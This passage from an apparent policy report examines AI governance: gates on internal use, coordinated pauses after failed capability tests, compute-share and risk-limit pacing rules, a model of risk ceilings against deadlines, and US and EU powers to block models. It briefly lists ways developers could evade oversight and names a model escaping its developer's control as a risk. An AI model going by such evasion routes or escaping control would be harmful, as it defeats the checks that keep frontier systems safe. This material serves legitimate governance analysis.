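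A gate on internal use removes the head start but is harder to enforce. A developer can describe ordinary research as testing or safety work, or have an outside company do the work and send back the results. Inspectors would need both the model and records of how staff use it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would apply at this stage. Crowell & Moring report that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". This is an emergency power, so a developer would not need permission each time it began using a new model. Anthropic's promise to keep new models out of capability research for 14 days is more like a routine requirement, but only Anthropic enforces it.

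### Pausing together

A developer that pauses alone for six weeks after failing a test may lose its lead. The scheme proposed by Alaga and Schuett would protect its position by stopping its rivals too. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses work on that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work.
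4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds protections.
5. Work resumes once the models reach agreed safety thresholds.

In the best case, a developer that reports a failure loses time but not its place in the race, so it has less reason to hide the result. Under the scheme, though, a follower gains if the leader has to stop while the follower catches up on work the pause does not cover, and each rival will want to argue that its own model is not "similar". Alaga and Schuett leave open how to define similarity and what level of danger should trigger a pause. They suggest that developers make a pause less disruptive by planning other uses for their computing power in advance and avoiding promises about release dates.

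The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a law. If it were voluntary, whistleblowers or outside investigators could check compliance. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. However, the companies that paused in 2026 each made that decision separately.

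An agreement between rivals to stop work also closely resembles an agreement not to compete. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains that US courts would ask whether the cooperation stayed close to its stated purpose and whether the companies had shaped the standards to suit themselves. Sincere concern for safety would not by itself make the agreement legal. The complaint about protecting incumbents is more serious when companies help choose the pass mark, because they can then influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

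The US government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when AI Central wrote. A shared auditor would reduce direct contact between rivals, and Alaga and Schuett think it could avoid some antitrust concerns. A legal duty to pause would reduce those concerns further, because developers would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each other.

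### Four ways to pace development

The AI Futures Project has proposed rules that would slow dangerous development even when no model has failed a test. It calls the rules tentative, and none is law. It would start with the simplest rule and move towards the last, choosing only one of the middle two.

| Option | What a developer would have to do | How it could get round the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all its computing power to serve outside customers | Generate training data in advance, ready for when training resumes |
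| Minimum shares | Use, for example, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Have a customer generate training data and send it back |
| Older models for research | Use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months ago | Disguise AI research as some other use |
| Limit on risk | Keep its estimated existential risk (of human extinction or permanent loss of control) below, for example, 1% a month | Persuade the assessors that the risk is lower than it is |

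The minimum shares address the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research by requiring the developer to publish the code and results of its safety work, with limited exceptions. A developer that used its safety share to improve its models' capabilities would pay the whole cost and give its rivals much of the benefit. But a developer may keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which makes the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

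The nine-month lag reduces the reward for having the best model first, because the developer cannot immediately use that model to build the next one. Customers might get the model before the developer's own researchers, who usually get it first. The lag also slows research most when models are improving fastest.

The limit on risk is the only option that directly rewards making a model safer. A developer that used a safer but less efficient design could move faster than one that did not. But this limit relies on judgments that companies would press hard to influence, and a hostile government could use those judgments to punish a particular company. The other limits are cruder but easier to apply equally.

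### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

A government that fears foreign rivals may want to promise both that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will not fall too far behind. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that the government may be unable to keep both promises. Its ability to do so depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody has measured.

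The worked example uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, as Gan's model of three racing companies did. At full speed, the dangerous period lasts 18 months. The deadline allows every level of capability to arrive up to 12 months late, so the developer has at most 30 months. Without any safety research, the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which would lead to a catastrophe in about 11 days on average. The hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so safety research has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57.

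Let a be the productivity of safety research, with a = 1 for the value that fits the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the developer puts all its computing power into safety, the logarithm of the protection factor grows by at most 0.236a a month. The shortest possible time is therefore:

ln(2.82/0.0492) ÷ 0.236a = 17.2/a months

This fits into 30 months only if a is at least 0.57. Below that, no rule can provide both guarantees.

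An a above 0.57 is not enough by itself, because the developer also needs computing power to build the model. In Gan's solution, the developer spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows the original development path a year late. Since computing power quadruples in that year, the developer can repeat the path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The developer then keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. Gan's results don't show whether it can keep both when a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

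At a = 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed example. Customers also go without service for 30 months, losing 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If the government can be sure that a is at least 1, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety research reduces that loss to 4.1 per cent. Better evidence about safety research therefore reduces what customers lose under the same promise.

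Rules that fix shares of computing power avoid the conflict by guaranteeing only the dates. Their effect on risk then depends on how much safety research achieves (a). If it achieved nothing, Gan's version of the minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because a slower developer would spend longer operating each dangerous model.

These figures come from judgments, not measurements, and in the model the developer is assumed to obey the rule. Real developers would also consider which limit the government would relax first. If they expected it to relax the ceiling at the deadline, they would have less reason to invest in safety early, because they could count on a waiver. A law with both a deadline and a ceiling should therefore specify which takes precedence. The ceiling also permits more danger than it may seem to. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months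 gives a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, although the policies Gan simulates stay far below that.

### What governments can block

As of early December 2026, the United States had no general federal requirement that a model pass a safety review before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the June order explicitly creates no requirement for licensing or advance approval. The September accord is also voluntary.

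The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a provider can release a model without the Commission's approval and contest any objections afterwards. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' sales, and a developer that expected to gain more than that from an early release might accept the fine more readily than a recall.

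| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary | No |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, but without routine approval before release |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force | No, it requires information |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Yes, unless the review runs out of time |
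| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, in an emergency, including internal use |
| Anthropic's proposed bill | Private draft | Yes, through a federal judge |

An audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois, gives outsiders information but does not itself stop a release. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation, so it might affect the Illinois requirement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. That draft would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models.

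The federal bills may change considerably. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. His new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

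The proposed blocking powers also differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of either more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from arbitrary decisions, but it would make a model that nobody has tested thoroughly hard to block. The power would therefore depend on evaluators having enough access and time to find the danger. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would have to submit its model for review first and could release it without the government's agreement only if the reviewers ran out of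 time.
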